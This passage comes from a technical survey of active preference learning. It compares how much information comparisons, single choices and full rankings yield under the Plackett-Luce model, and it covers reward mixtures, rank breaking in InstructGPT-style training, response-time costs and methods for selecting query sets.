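The person is equally likely to pick C under either value of θ, so picking it reveals nothing. When they pick something else, the softmax formula leaves A and B in the same proportions as in the comparison. The gain of the choice query is therefore

P(not C) × gain of the comparison.

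With C at 1, the information gain is 0.755 × 0.473 = 0.357 bits. With C at 6, the person picks C 98% of the time, so the query yields almost no information.

The four speeds show the same effect. Comparing only the fastest with the slowest gives 0.725 bits, which is more than picking the best of all four (0.542 bits) but less than ranking all four (0.832 bits).

Under Plackett-Luce, ranking a set of options never gives less information than ranking part of it. The proof uses a clock for each option x that rings after an exponentially distributed time with rate exp(R(x)). The probability that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so after one clock rings, the others behave as if they had just started. The next ring is then a softmax choice among the remaining options, and the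 order of the rings is a Plackett-Luce ranking.

Removing some clocks doesn't change when the others ring. The order of A and B within a longer ranking therefore has the same distribution as their order in a comparison. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) states this property for pairs, where Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry. The clocks extend it to subsets of any size. For a set S and a subset T, the chain rule then gives

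I(θ; ranking of S) = I(θ; order of T) + I(θ; ranking of S | order of T).

The last term is a mutual information, so it can't be negative. The proof fails for single choices because someone who picks C hasn't revealed which of A and B they prefer.

Adding an option to a choice query reduces the information gain most when everyone likes that option best, and hardly at all when nobody would pick it. Adding either kind of option to a ranking query doesn't reduce the information gain, but the proof doesn't account for the extra time and mistakes that a longer ranking may bring.

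### Estimating the gain of a ranking

Six options can be ranked in 720 ways, and ten in about 3.6 million. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers and colleagues use sampling to avoid listing every possible ranking.

1. Draw N posterior samples θ₁, …, θ_N from the belief.
2. For each θᵢ, simulate one ranking xᵢ, using the Plackett-Luce probabilities.
3. Calculate the probability of each simulated ranking under every posterior sample.
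4. Estimate the gain as the average over i of log₂ [P(xᵢ | θᵢ) / P̄(xᵢ)], where P̄(xᵢ) is the average of P(xᵢ | θⱼ) over all N samples.

The ratio divides a ranking's probability under the sample that produced it by its average probability under the whole belief. Suppose the program samples a person who likes speed and simulates the ranking A, B, C, D. That ranking has a probability of 0.313 under "likes speed" and 0.0008 under "dislikes speed", for an average of 0.157, so it contributes log₂(0.313 / 0.157), or almost 1 bit. The ranking A, D, C, B is equally likely under both and contributes nothing. The reverse of the first ranking, D, C, B, A, contributes about −7.7 bits, but someone who likes speed gives it less than once in a thousand rankings.

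Simulating rankings requires N² ranking probabilities, while listing every answer requires K! × N. With the 100 posterior samples that Myers and colleagues used, simulation requires 10,000 probabilities for any K, and listing requires 2,400 for four options and 72,000 for six. At that sample size, it makes sense to list the answers for up to four options and simulate rankings for six or more.

For the same posterior samples, the two methods agree on average, but simulating rankings adds random error. In the four-speed example, the standard error with N = 100 is about 0.07 bits. A program that picks the query with the highest estimate from a large pool will tend to pick one whose information gain was overestimated. Simulating several rankings from each posterior sample reduces this error, but the log₂ N ceiling still applies.

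The same method works for a batch of ranking queries. For each posterior sample, the program simulates one ranking per query and multiplies their probabilities before averaging over the samples.

### Why rankings can separate groups of people

So far, θ has described a single set of preferences, but Myers and colleagues let it describe several. Their example is a robot that puts a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, so adding the banana might knock other fruit down. Another shelf has space but usually holds cooked meals, and the third has plenty of space but is for toys. People can reasonably disagree about which shelf is best, and a reward model that averages their preferences may suit none of them.

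The model divides the population into M groups, each with its own linear reward and share of the answers. The system doesn't know which group an answer comes from, so the probability of a ranking is its Plackett-Luce probability under each group's reward, averaged over the groups in proportion to their shares. The program has to average the probability of the whole ranking, because one person made all the choices in it. Averaging separately at each choice would allow that person to change groups partway through.

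Comparisons can fail to identify such groups, even with unlimited data. *MoPLEx* (2026), which applies these mixtures to chatbots, gives an example with four responses:

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Population 2 | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In both populations, half the people prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and everyone prefers both A and B to either C or D. Comparisons of two responses would give the same results in both populations, and so would rankings of any three. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and rankings of all four responses show this.

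*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that M groups are not identifiable in general from rankings of 2M − 1 or fewer options, so two groups need rankings of at least four options. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves similar limits for some kinds of partial ranking, so leaving out part of the order can make the groups unidentifiable again.

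There is also a condition that guarantees success. Myers and colleagues extend a result from the 2016 work to show that rankings of K options are enough if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!,

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Six options are enough for two groups, eight for six groups, and ten for 24. The guarantee assumes unlimited answers and excludes exceptional values of the parameters. It also leaves one constant undetermined in each group's reward, since adding the same amount to every option never changes a choice. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the four-response example shows.

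The original result covered rankings of one fixed set of K options, which leaves an active learner no queries to choose between. A short argument extends it to a larger pool. If two different sets of parameters predicted the same answers to every query, they would have to differ in the groups' shares or in the reward difference between some two options. Any query containing those two options would then contradict the original result.

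Recording who gave each answer is another way to separate the groups. If the same person compares A with B and C with D, their two answers show which preferences occur together. Myers and colleagues object that separating the data by person uses it inefficiently, and that one person can have several sets of preferences, like a timid driver who becomes aggressive when late. But when preferences are stable and each person gives many answers, recording who answered seems simpler than asking everyone to rank six options.

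### Experiments with rankings of six

Myers and colleagues tested their method with 1,000 recorded landings in Lunar Lander and 351 recordings of a real Fetch robot shelving the banana. All the main experiments used two groups and rankings of six.

An initial simulation tested whether modelling the groups was necessary. It used 100 simulated pairs of people with different rewards, and each pair answered 15 randomly chosen queries. A model with two rewards became more accurate as it received more answers. The median error of a model with one reward hardly changed, and its average error rose, mainly because of pairs whose preferences were far apart.

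They then simulated 75 pairs of people to compare ways of choosing the queries. Besides the Lunar Lander savings reported earlier, information gain needed about 25% less data than either random selection or volume removal to predict rankings equally well on the Fetch task. It did not estimate the Fetch weights significantly better. They suggest this may be because the set of recordings was small. In Lunar Lander, robots trained on the learned rewards also performed better when the queries were chosen by information gain (p < 0.05).

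In Lunar Lander, 24 people each ranked recordings online under one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The instruction changed at random between queries, and the learning program wasn't given it. For the banana task, 26 people worked online in pairs, and the program wasn't given the identity of the member who answered. Each participant or pair ranked 15 sets chosen by information gain, 15 chosen at random and 10 for evaluation.

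| Task | Participants | Data saved compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 24 individuals | About 35% |
| Banana | 13 pairs | About 10% |

In Lunar Lander, nine or ten rankings chosen by information gain were as useful for predicting new answers as 15 chosen at random. Learning was significantly faster with information gain in both Lunar Lander and the banana task, although the two methods ended up at similar levels in the banana task.

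The people's rankings remained difficult to predict. With rewards fitted to the 15 random queries, the average log-likelihood of a new ranking was −5.91 in Lunar Lander and −4.70 in the banana task. Assigning equal probability to all 720 orders would score −6.58, assuming natural logarithms, so the Lunar Lander model was only modestly better than guessing. A simple one-reward model did worse than guessing, with a score of −8.23.

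Another simulation used five groups and rankings of six options. Information gain clearly beat the other methods, even though the guarantee requires eight options for five groups. In a related test, assuming three or seven groups instead of five did not make learning significantly worse, but assuming one did. A rough upper estimate of the number of groups may therefore be good enough.

These results show that information gain is a good way to choose ranking queries. Every method in the main comparisons asked people to rank six options, so the results don't show that rankings are a better use of people's time than comparisons or single choices.

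### Pairs from one ranking are not separate answers

A ranking of K options implies an order for K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four options and 36 for nine. Extracting these pairs is called rank breaking, and it lets a program reuse software written for pairwise comparisons. For a top-m answer, *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) counts m(2K − m − 1)/2 pairs, so naming the best two of four in order gives five.

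The pairs are not independent, even when θ is known. If three options have equal rewards, A beats B half the time and A beats C half the time. If the pairs were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time, but A comes first in a third of rankings. Once someone has ranked A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C.

Scoring a ranking as separate answers about each pair overstates its information gain. The gains from the six pairs of speeds add up to 2.15 bits, although learning whether the person likes speed is worth only 1 bit. Scoring the six answers jointly, as if six people of the same kind had each answered one comparison, gives 0.927 bits, which is still more than the ranking's 0.832 bits.

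The effect on the belief is larger. Suppose the two kinds of people are equally likely at first, and someone ranks the speeds A, B, C, D. The table shows the odds that this person likes speed under different treatments of the same ranking.

| How the program treats the ranking | Odds of "likes speed" |
|---|---|
| One Plackett-Luce answer | 403 to 1 |
| Six independent comparisons | 22,026 to 1 |
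| Six comparisons, each with weight 1/(K − 1) | 28 to 1 |
| Six comparisons, averaged | 5 to 1 |

An overconfident belief also leads to worse queries, because the system stops asking about things it wrongly considers settled.

Under Plackett-Luce, pairs with no option in common, such as A with B and C with D, are independent because they depend on separate clocks. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) uses this to break a ranking into independent comparisons, but discards the other pairs. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes that filling a query with copies of the same two options would give ⌊K/2⌋ independent comparisons from one ranking. It adds that this may be an artefact of the model, since a real person is unlikely to judge each pair of copies afresh.

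### Training on rankings

The best-known use of rankings for chatbots is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked labellers to rank K responses to each prompt, where K was between four and nine. When they shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response could appear in K − 1 separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. The model then processed each response only once and predicted new preferences much better.

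*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as the usual practice. Averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating training. But the loss consists of separate Bradley-Terry terms, and it gives a ranking of nine responses the same total weight as a ranking of four, even though the longer ranking usually contains more information. If every ranking has the same length, the weight doesn't change which rewards fit best. The weight does affect a belief about the rewards, as the 5-to-1 odds in the table show.

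*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares fitting whole rankings under Plackett-Luce with fitting the pairs split from them. It assumes a linear reward and complete rankings. Both methods converge to the true weights, which helps explain why InstructGPT's approach worked. Fitting whole rankings has a smaller error once there is enough data.

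Zhu and colleagues ran simulations with three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings. Whole-ranking estimates had smaller errors as the data grew, and their advantage over split pairs was larger for rankings of nine options than for rankings of four. Zhu and colleagues' error bounds for limited data seem to favour split pairs, since only the bound for whole rankings grows with K, but they attribute this to a loose proof. *Minimax-optimal Inference* proves that split pairs can reach the optimal error rate when the options in each query are assigned at random. This proof doesn't cover active learners, which choose their options deliberately.

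Splitting is riskier with partial answers. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) notes that using every pair from a partial order, with equal weights, can leave an error that remains even with infinite data. For example, someone who likes speed prefers B to C 73% of the time. But a best-and-worst answer reveals the order of B and C only if at least one of them is picked as best or worst, and B is ahead in 76% of those answers. A model fitted only to this pair would overestimate the difference however many answers it had.

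Picking only the best option doesn't cause this bias. If A wins among A, B and C, the implied pairs are A over B and A over C. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) shows that under Plackett-Luce, A's share of the queries that either A or B wins approaches the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. But the K − 1 pairs still come from one choice, so updating the belief shouldn't treat them as K − 1 separate answers.

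For active learning, the simplest safe approach is to store each ranking as one record and use its Plackett-Luce probability for both the score and the update. This probability takes only K − 1 softmax terms to calculate, so splitting the ranking into pairs saves little computation. When testing a reward model, all the pairs from one ranking should stay together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the model can predict some test pairs from training pairs that imply the answer.

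## How many options to show

A choice among K options gives at most log₂ K bits of information, which grows slowly with K. A full ranking gives at most log₂(K!) bits, which grows much faster, because K options can be ordered in K! ways.

| K | Most a choice can give, in bits | Most a ranking can give, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.58 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 6.91 |
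| 8 | 3.00 | 15.30 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 21.79 |

Because of these ceilings, a system needs at least 20 comparisons, ten choices among four options, or five rankings of four options to learn 20 bits about θ.

A choice reaches its ceiling only if every option is equally likely to be the best under the current belief and the person almost never makes a mistake. For a ranking, all K! orders must be equally likely, which may be impossible with a linear reward. With two features, the order of the options changes only when θ turns past a direction in which two of them tie. Each pair ties in two opposite directions, so at most K(K − 1) orders are possible. Ten options therefore have at most 90 possible orders instead of 3.6 million, so ranking them gives at most 6.5 bits.

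### When the options are nearly tied

At the opposite extreme, the person finds all the options about equally good and the answer is mostly noise. Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer determines θ near the current estimate, shows how much extra options are worth in this case. For a choice query with β = 1, it is

F = p₁(Φ₁ − Φ̄)(Φ₁ − Φ̄)ᵀ + … + p_K(Φ_K − Φ̄)(Φ_K − Φ̄)ᵀ,

where Φₖ is the feature vector of option k, pₖ is the probability of picking it, and Φ̄ is the average of the feature vectors weighted by those probabilities. F is the covariance matrix of the features of whichever option the person picks. With two options it reduces to the earlier formula, p(1 − p)ψψᵀ.

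The sum of the diagonal entries of F is the total precision over all directions. If the belief is narrow and equally uncertain in every direction, the information gain is proportional to this sum.

Suppose all K options are equally likely to be picked and every pair is the same distance D apart. The total is then the average squared distance from the centre, which equals the sum of the squared distances between pairs divided by K². There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a choice has a total of

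(K − 1)D² / (2K).

For a comparison this is D²/4, so a choice among K options is worth 2(K − 1)/K comparisons, which is always less than 2.

A ranking is a series of choices among K options, then K − 1, and so on down to two. Adding up their values gives

2(K − H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

| K | Choice, worth in comparisons | Ranking, worth in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
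| 4 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

When options are nearly tied, going from two options to four makes a choice 50% more informative, but going from four to ten adds only another 20%. A ranking keeps gaining value, with each extra option adding the equivalent of almost two comparisons.

### Options that differ in only one way

K options can be equally far apart only if they differ in at least K − 1 independent directions. If they differ in only one direction, like the coffee robot's four speeds, choosing among many near-tied options can't give more information than comparing the two extremes.

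The Fisher information of a choice is the variance of the picked option's position. If the extremes are a distance L apart, this variance is at most L²/4, and it reaches that value only when each extreme is picked half the time, as in a near-tied comparison of the two. Adding an option in between moves some picks towards the middle, which lowers the variance. A choice among four evenly spaced options gives 56% as much information as the comparison, and a choice among ten gives 41%.

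This result holds only when the options are nearly tied. If the person would obviously prefer one extreme to the other, comparing the two reveals little, and adding an option in between can help.

Rankings lose less value. Ranking four evenly spaced options is worth 1.4 comparisons of the two most extreme options, and ranking ten is worth 3.2. Both are still far below the 3.8 and 14.1 for options that differ in many ways.

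### Between the two extremes

Real answers fall between pure noise and no noise. Suppose the person has one favourite among four options, the other three are equally good, and each option is equally likely to be the favourite. The next table compares asking for the best of all four with asking for the better of two, for different sizes of the favourite's advantage.

| Favourite's advantage (reward × β) | Favourite picked from four | Choice among four, bits | Comparison of two, bits | Choice worth, in comparisons |
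|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.0014 | 0.0009 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 48% | 0.170 | 0.080 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 87% | 1.237 | 0.362 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 99% | 1.925 | 0.488 | 3.9 |

The last column approaches 1.5, the value for near-ties, as the advantage shrinks, and 4 as it grows, because half of all comparisons leave out the favourite and provide no information.

If the favourite has an advantage of 1, a person comparing it with another option picks it 73% of the time, and two such people agree 61% of the time. That rate of agreement is near the bottom of the range that Melo and colleagues gave for labellers of language-model answers. When questions are this noisy, a choice among four options gives about as much information as two comparisons, so it is more efficient only if it takes less than about twice as long as one comparison.

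### Finding the best option

Much of the theory on larger queries concerns finding the best of n options, without any features to connect them. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study a system that repeatedly shows K of the options and sees which one wins. It has to name a near-best option, meaning one that would beat the true best with a probability above ½ − ε. It must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, the number of queries needed is of the order of

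(n/ε²) ln(1/δ).

K does not appear in this formula, so showing ten options at a time needs about as many queries as showing two. Saha and Gopalan explain that the extra competition for first place cancels any benefit of testing more options at once.

If the person instead names the best m options in order, the number of queries falls by a factor of m. Both results are lower bounds, which algorithms in the same paper match to within logarithmic factors. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), a companion paper by the same two researchers, reports the same pattern when the goal is to rank all n options.

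These results ignore constant factors such as 2, so they agree with the values for near-ties, where a choice is never worth more than two comparisons. Naming the best three of ten options in order is worth 5.3 comparisons, about three times the 1.8 for naming only the best.

The results depend on several assumptions:

- Answers follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, and the rewards and the noise are the same however many options the person sees.
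- Each option has its own unknown reward, so an answer about some options reveals nothing about the rest. With a linear reward, every answer also informs the system about options it has not shown.
- The cost is the number of queries. A ranking of ten counts the same as a comparison.
- The bounds describe the worst case, where many options can be nearly tied.

The last assumption matters a lot. If nobody makes mistakes, finding the best of 100 options takes 99 pairwise comparisons but only 11 choices from sets of ten, because each choice eliminates nine options instead of one.

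### What an answer costs in time

Information per second is a fairer measure than information per query. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a system that learns to tell positive words from negative ones. The system's θ is a set of 301 weights on features of each word. A person can label a single word, pick the most positive or most negative word from a list and label it, or rank a list and mark where the positive words end. The paper uses the softmax formula to model picks and Plackett-Luce to model rankings.

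They timed people on the online platform Prolific, using lists of two to eight words. Their fitted times in seconds are

- picking and labelling one word: 4.01 + 0.63K
- ranking and dividing the list: −0.32 + 4.41K.

Each extra word therefore adds seven times as much time to a ranking as to a pick. A separate experiment used lists of four words and measured how many interactions the system needed to classify 75% of words correctly. Multiplying that number by the time per interaction gives the total time.

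| Query | Interactions needed | Seconds each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Pick one of four and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Rank four and divide the list | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

Ranking reduced the number of interactions by 85% but the time by only 42%. Picking one word saved slightly more time than ranking, even though it took more than twice as many interactions.

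The program in the learning experiment simulated the answers by drawing each word's score from a distribution based on earlier human ratings. The response times came from people who never trained a classifier, so the total times combine simulated accuracy with real speed. If people make more mistakes when ranking than the simulation assumed, the true time for rankings would be longer.

There is some sign that people answer less reliably when ranking words than when picking them. Of 101 participants, 83 passed the quality checks for picking, but only 63 passed those for ranking. The checks used pairs of words such as "happy" and "sad", so longer lists don't explain the difference. But a ranking answer also includes the dividing line, which gives people another way to fail.

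The savings also depend partly on the labels. A ranking of four words comes with four labels, so the 191 rankings included 764 labels. A preference query for a robot or chatbot has no such labels, so the benefit of ranking would probably be smaller.

The paper's figure of about 4.3 bits for the most information that ranking four words can give is wrong. Its own formula, log₂ (K + 1)!, gives 6.9 bits for K = 4, because 24 orders and five places for the dividing line make 120 possible answers. The error doesn't affect the experiments, where the program estimated the information gain directly. The corrected value fits the results better, since labelling single words took 6.9 times as many interactions as ranking four.

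### Choosing K by bits per second

To choose the type and size of query, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues maximise

information gain / expected response time.

They found that the relative gains of different queries stayed roughly constant during learning, so the program estimates them only a few times. For picks, the rate was highest with three words. Picking one word from ten reduced the error faster per interaction than picking from three, but more slowly per second. For rankings, the rate kept rising up to ten words, the largest size they allowed, and ranking ten words had the highest rate overall. Their cost-aware method cut the estimated learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

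The case for ten-word rankings relies on estimated response times, because nobody tested rankings of that length. A straight line fitted the measured times slightly better than a curve based on K², explaining 37% of the variation instead of 36%. For ten words, the line predicts 44 seconds and the curve predicts 52. If we value rankings by the near-tie formula, 2(K − H), the rate is highest at ten words using the line, but at seven using the curve.

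The interface also accounts for part of the response time. With two words, picking and ranking reveal the same preference, but the fitted times are 5.3 seconds for picking and 8.5 seconds for ranking. To rank, people had to move words into order and place a bar to divide the list. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues show that with different response times the best query could even be a pick from two words, so their recommendation may not hold for another interface.

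Other timings of rankings are similar. *How Hard Is It to Rank Items in Surveys?*, by the research firm MeasuringU, estimates that a ranking takes about 7 seconds plus 5 seconds per item, based on the first ranking question in each of 12 surveys. People were about 20 seconds faster on the second ranking question, so a short test with inexperienced people could make rankings look slower than they are with practice.

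For long chatbot answers, reading probably takes most of the time. If it takes all of the time, the time is proportional to K, and a near-tied comparison gives half a comparison's worth of information per answer read. Picking the best of four gives 0.38, and ranking four gives 0.96. If people have to read every answer carefully anyway, it makes sense to ask for the full ranking. This supports InstructGPT's use of rankings, as long as sorting the answers takes little extra time.

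### How noise changes with the number of options

All of these calculations assume that β is the same for every K. A longer list could lower β, because people have more to read and remember. It could also raise β if the extra options show more clearly what the question is about.

Economists have studied how the number of options affects people's choices with choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical options such as routes with different travel times and costs. In *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005) varied the number of options and four other aspects of the design. They fitted a softmax model and let its scale parameter, which plays the role of β, depend on the design. All five aspects affected how consistently people chose, but they did not systematically change the estimates of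 how much people would pay.

Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015), in *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, reached similar conclusions about noise and willingness to pay. They also found that people were more likely to abandon the survey when each question had five options. A measure based only on completed answers doesn't capture this increase in dropout.

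Other studies found less of a problem. In *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, a 2010 British study by Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues, some of the more complex designs had less noise, and people seemed to cope well with many options. *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, by Weng, Morrison and colleagues, found evidence that adding options can make choosing both easier and harder. A longer list is more likely to include something that suits the person, but it is also more complex.

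The most directly relevant evidence on rankings comes from Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019), in *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*. They asked more than 7,000 people to order either two or four photographs of food by similarity to a reference photograph. Their program, InfoTuple, chose some queries by information gain and others at random. For the same total labelling time, InfoTuple's rankings of four photographs predicted new answers better than its comparisons of two.

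People's answers also agreed slightly better with the fitted model when they ordered four photographs. Canal and colleagues suggest that extra photographs make it clearer which kind of similarity matters. For example, a dish can resemble one photograph in colour and another in ingredients, and a third photograph may indicate whether to compare colour or ingredients.

However, the difference was only about 0.01 standard deviations, which is what their p-value of 0.007 implies with over 80,000 answers of each size. They also measured agreement with a model fitted to the same answers, not whether people would give the same answer again. A cautious reading is that ordering four photographs was about as reliable as ordering two.

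In a separate timing test, Canal and colleagues found that response time rose only modestly up to six photographs, but was much longer beyond that. They didn't measure how consistent the answers to these longer lists were.

### Best-and-worst questions in real surveys

Chrzan and Patterson (2006), in *Testing for the Optimal Number of Attributes in MaxDiff Questions*, varied the number of options in best-and-worst questions across three surveys about holiday activities, with about 3,000 people in total. Each person saw a fixed number of activities per question, between three and eight, and picked the most and least appealing. A company that sells software for such surveys published the study.

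Longer lists generally took more time, but the time grew much more slowly than the length of the list. In the second survey, the median time for 19 questions was 207 seconds with three activities per question and 362 seconds with eight. In the first survey, drop-out rose with the number of activities per question, but the other two surveys showed no consistent pattern.

Noise was almost the same at every size. The researchers couldn't formally test the differences, because their test requires the estimated preferences to be the same at every size, and these differed slightly. The accuracy of predictions of new answers didn't differ significantly between sizes in most tests, although questions with three activities seemed to do a little worse.

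Chrzan and Patterson recommend four or five items per question. They estimate that people can answer 20 questions with four items in the same time as 15 questions with seven. The near-tie calculation supports them. If people pick the best and then choose the worst of the rest by a softmax over negated rewards, a question is worth

2(K − 1)/K + 2(K − 2)/(K − 1) comparisons.

This is 2.8 for four items and 3.4 for seven, so the 20 four-item questions are equivalent to about 57 comparisons and the 15 seven-item questions to about 51.

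### The ten-option recommendation with rising noise

None of these studies provides a curve for β that would apply to robot movements or chatbot answers. But we can calculate how much the noise would have to increase before a recommendation changed.

For near-ties, information is proportional to β². Suppose β falls by 5% with each option beyond two. Someone who puts two options in the right order 75% of the time in a comparison would then put the same two in the right order 67% of the time when ranking ten. The next table shows how many comparisons' worth of information the system gets per minute, calculated by dividing the near-tie values by the response times that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues fitted.

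| K | Choice, constant β | Choice, falling β | Ranking, constant β | Ranking, falling β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 9.9 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 18.1 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 4.6 | 19.4 | 8.5 |

With constant noise, ranking ten options is best, as in the original paper. With falling β, the best ranking has five options, but picking the best of three options is better than any ranking. Rankings of ten would then give about 30% less information per minute than choices among three.

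Even a smaller rise in noise can matter, because ranking ten options loses its advantage over picking the best of four once β is 16% lower for the ranking than for the choice. The 5% in the table is an assumption, and the surveys and photograph rankings suggest that β may barely change up to four or five options. Ranking ten options is much riskier, because its advantage depends on response time and noise both staying favourable at sizes larger than people have tested.

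The response times include the time for labelling words, so the table can't guide the choice of K for other tasks. To get numbers for another task, researchers can run a pilot study in which they give people queries of several sizes in random order, record the response times, and fit one set of reward parameters with a separate β for each size and type of query. The queries should share many of the same options, because otherwise harder options in the longer lists could look like extra noise.

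The program can then calculate each candidate query's information gain with the β for its size and type, divide it by the expected response time, and ask the query with the highest result. If the fitted reward parameters also change with K, as they did slightly in the holiday surveys, adjusting β is not enough, and the program should use the query size that best predicts the choices it will have to make.

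## Choosing which options to show together

Once K is set, the program must decide which K options to show. With 100 trajectories, there are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 sets of three, 3.9 million sets of four and about 17 trillion sets of ten. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁹ possible batches of ten queries with four options each. Every practical method therefore searches only a small part of the possibilities.

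### Random sets and simulated annealing

The simplest search draws random sets, scores each by its information gain and keeps the best. With 10,000 random sets of four options, the search is almost certain to find one in the top 0.1%, but it has only a 22% chance of finding any of the best 100. That may be good enough if many sets are nearly as good as the best one, but probably not if good sets are rare.

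*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* uses simulated annealing instead. In its Lunar Lander task, 1,000 recorded landings make about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ possible sets of six. Annealing concentrates its search near sets that already score well, but it has more settings to tune and isn't guaranteed to find the best set in a limited time.

When the scores come from simulated rankings, the exponential clocks from the Plackett-Luce proof can reduce the random error in comparisons between sets. At the start, the program draws one random number for each pair of option and posterior sample, and uses it to set that option's clock in every query. Two sets that share three options then get the same simulated order for those three in each sample, so much of the error cancels when the program compares the sets.

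### Adding one option at a time

Stepwise selection can also build a single query. The program starts with one option, adds whichever other option raises the information gain most, and repeats this until the query has K options. Choosing four of 100 trajectories this way takes 294 evaluations after the first option, compared with 3.9 million for a full search. A query with only one option gives no information, so the first option must be chosen another way, such as at random or by searching all pairs.

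The 63% guarantee for building batches doesn't cover choosing the options within a query. It requires that an addition never lowers the gain and that returns diminish. Adding a query to a batch doesn't change the answers to the other queries, but adding an option to a choice query can change the person's answer and lower the gain, as it did when everyone preferred the extra option C.

Diminishing returns also fail, because an option gives no information when shown alone but can add up to 1 bit when shown with one other. Ranking queries meet the first condition but still don't have diminishing returns. When the options are nearly tied and equally far apart, the second, third, fourth and fifth options in a ranking add as much information as 1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6 comparisons, respectively.

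Stepwise selection can therefore get stuck. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of people, each with a different favourite among the slow routes A, B and C and no preference between the other two. Everyone prefers the fast routes E and F to all three. The first kind prefers E to F, and the other two kinds prefer F to E. Nobody makes mistakes when choosing.

The most informative pair is E and F, with a gain of 0.92 bits. Adding a slow route doesn't increase the gain, because nobody would pick it, so the program ends with 0.92 bits. Showing A, B and C would have given 1.58 bits. Swapping one option at a time doesn't help either, since any set with exactly one fast route gives no information. The gap grows with K. With eight kinds of people and eight slow routes, stepwise selection could stop at 1 bit when 3 bits were available.

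Such traps may be rare in practice. The best evidence is in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), where Mindermann, Shah and colleagues built queries with five options from a pool of 100. Stepwise selection took about 400 evaluations per query and did as well as the best of 10,000 random queries. But 10,000 queries are only 0.013% of the 75 million possible ones, so both methods could have missed much better sets.

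### When the options are reward functions

The options in those queries were reward functions rather than trajectories. The researchers started from how developers usually design a reward, which is to try one, watch what the system does and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. A reward that works in the training environment can still fail elsewhere.

In their example, Alice wants a program to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights on price and stopovers until the program picks the best flight on offer, a direct one for $7. But she forgets about overnight flights, because the program never wrongly chose one during training. When the program is given a different set of flights, it wrongly chooses an overnight one.

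Active inverse reward design asks Alice to choose between candidate reward functions. If two candidates ignore stops, one might lead the program to pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime one. Neither is the best flight, but if she chooses the second, she shows that she dislikes overnight flights.

The answer model is the usual softmax, with the reward of option k now being the average true reward of the behaviour that candidate k produces in the training environment. The information gain formula applies unchanged. Mindermann and colleagues calculate the behaviour for all 100 candidates in advance, so the program does no planning while the person waits. The true reward doesn't have to be in the pool, or even be of the same type as the candidates. In one test, choices among linear rewards were enough to learn a quadratic one.

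The experiments used a flight-shopping task with 100 flights and a small grid world with 20 hot or cold objects, each with 20 features. The main measure was regret, the reward lost in new environments by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one.

In the first test, the program drew queries of different sizes at random. The largest query contained every candidate, which amounts to asking the designer outright for the best reward function. Larger queries did better on the first question. But after as few as five questions, smaller queries had lower regret than the full set, even when the researchers repeated the full question 20 times.

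The upper limits on information explain this result. If the designer makes no mistakes, choosing the best of 100 candidates reveals at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and repeating the question reveals nothing new. Comparisons can eventually reveal the complete order of the candidates, which is worth up to 525 bits. A large set is therefore good for finding the favourite, but smaller sets are needed to learn the rest of the order. Mindermann and colleagues suggest starting with large queries and then shrinking them, but they did not test this.

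When the program chose queries by information gain, larger queries gave substantially lower total regret over the course of learning. The experiment used only simulated users, who answered large queries as reliably as small ones, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic.

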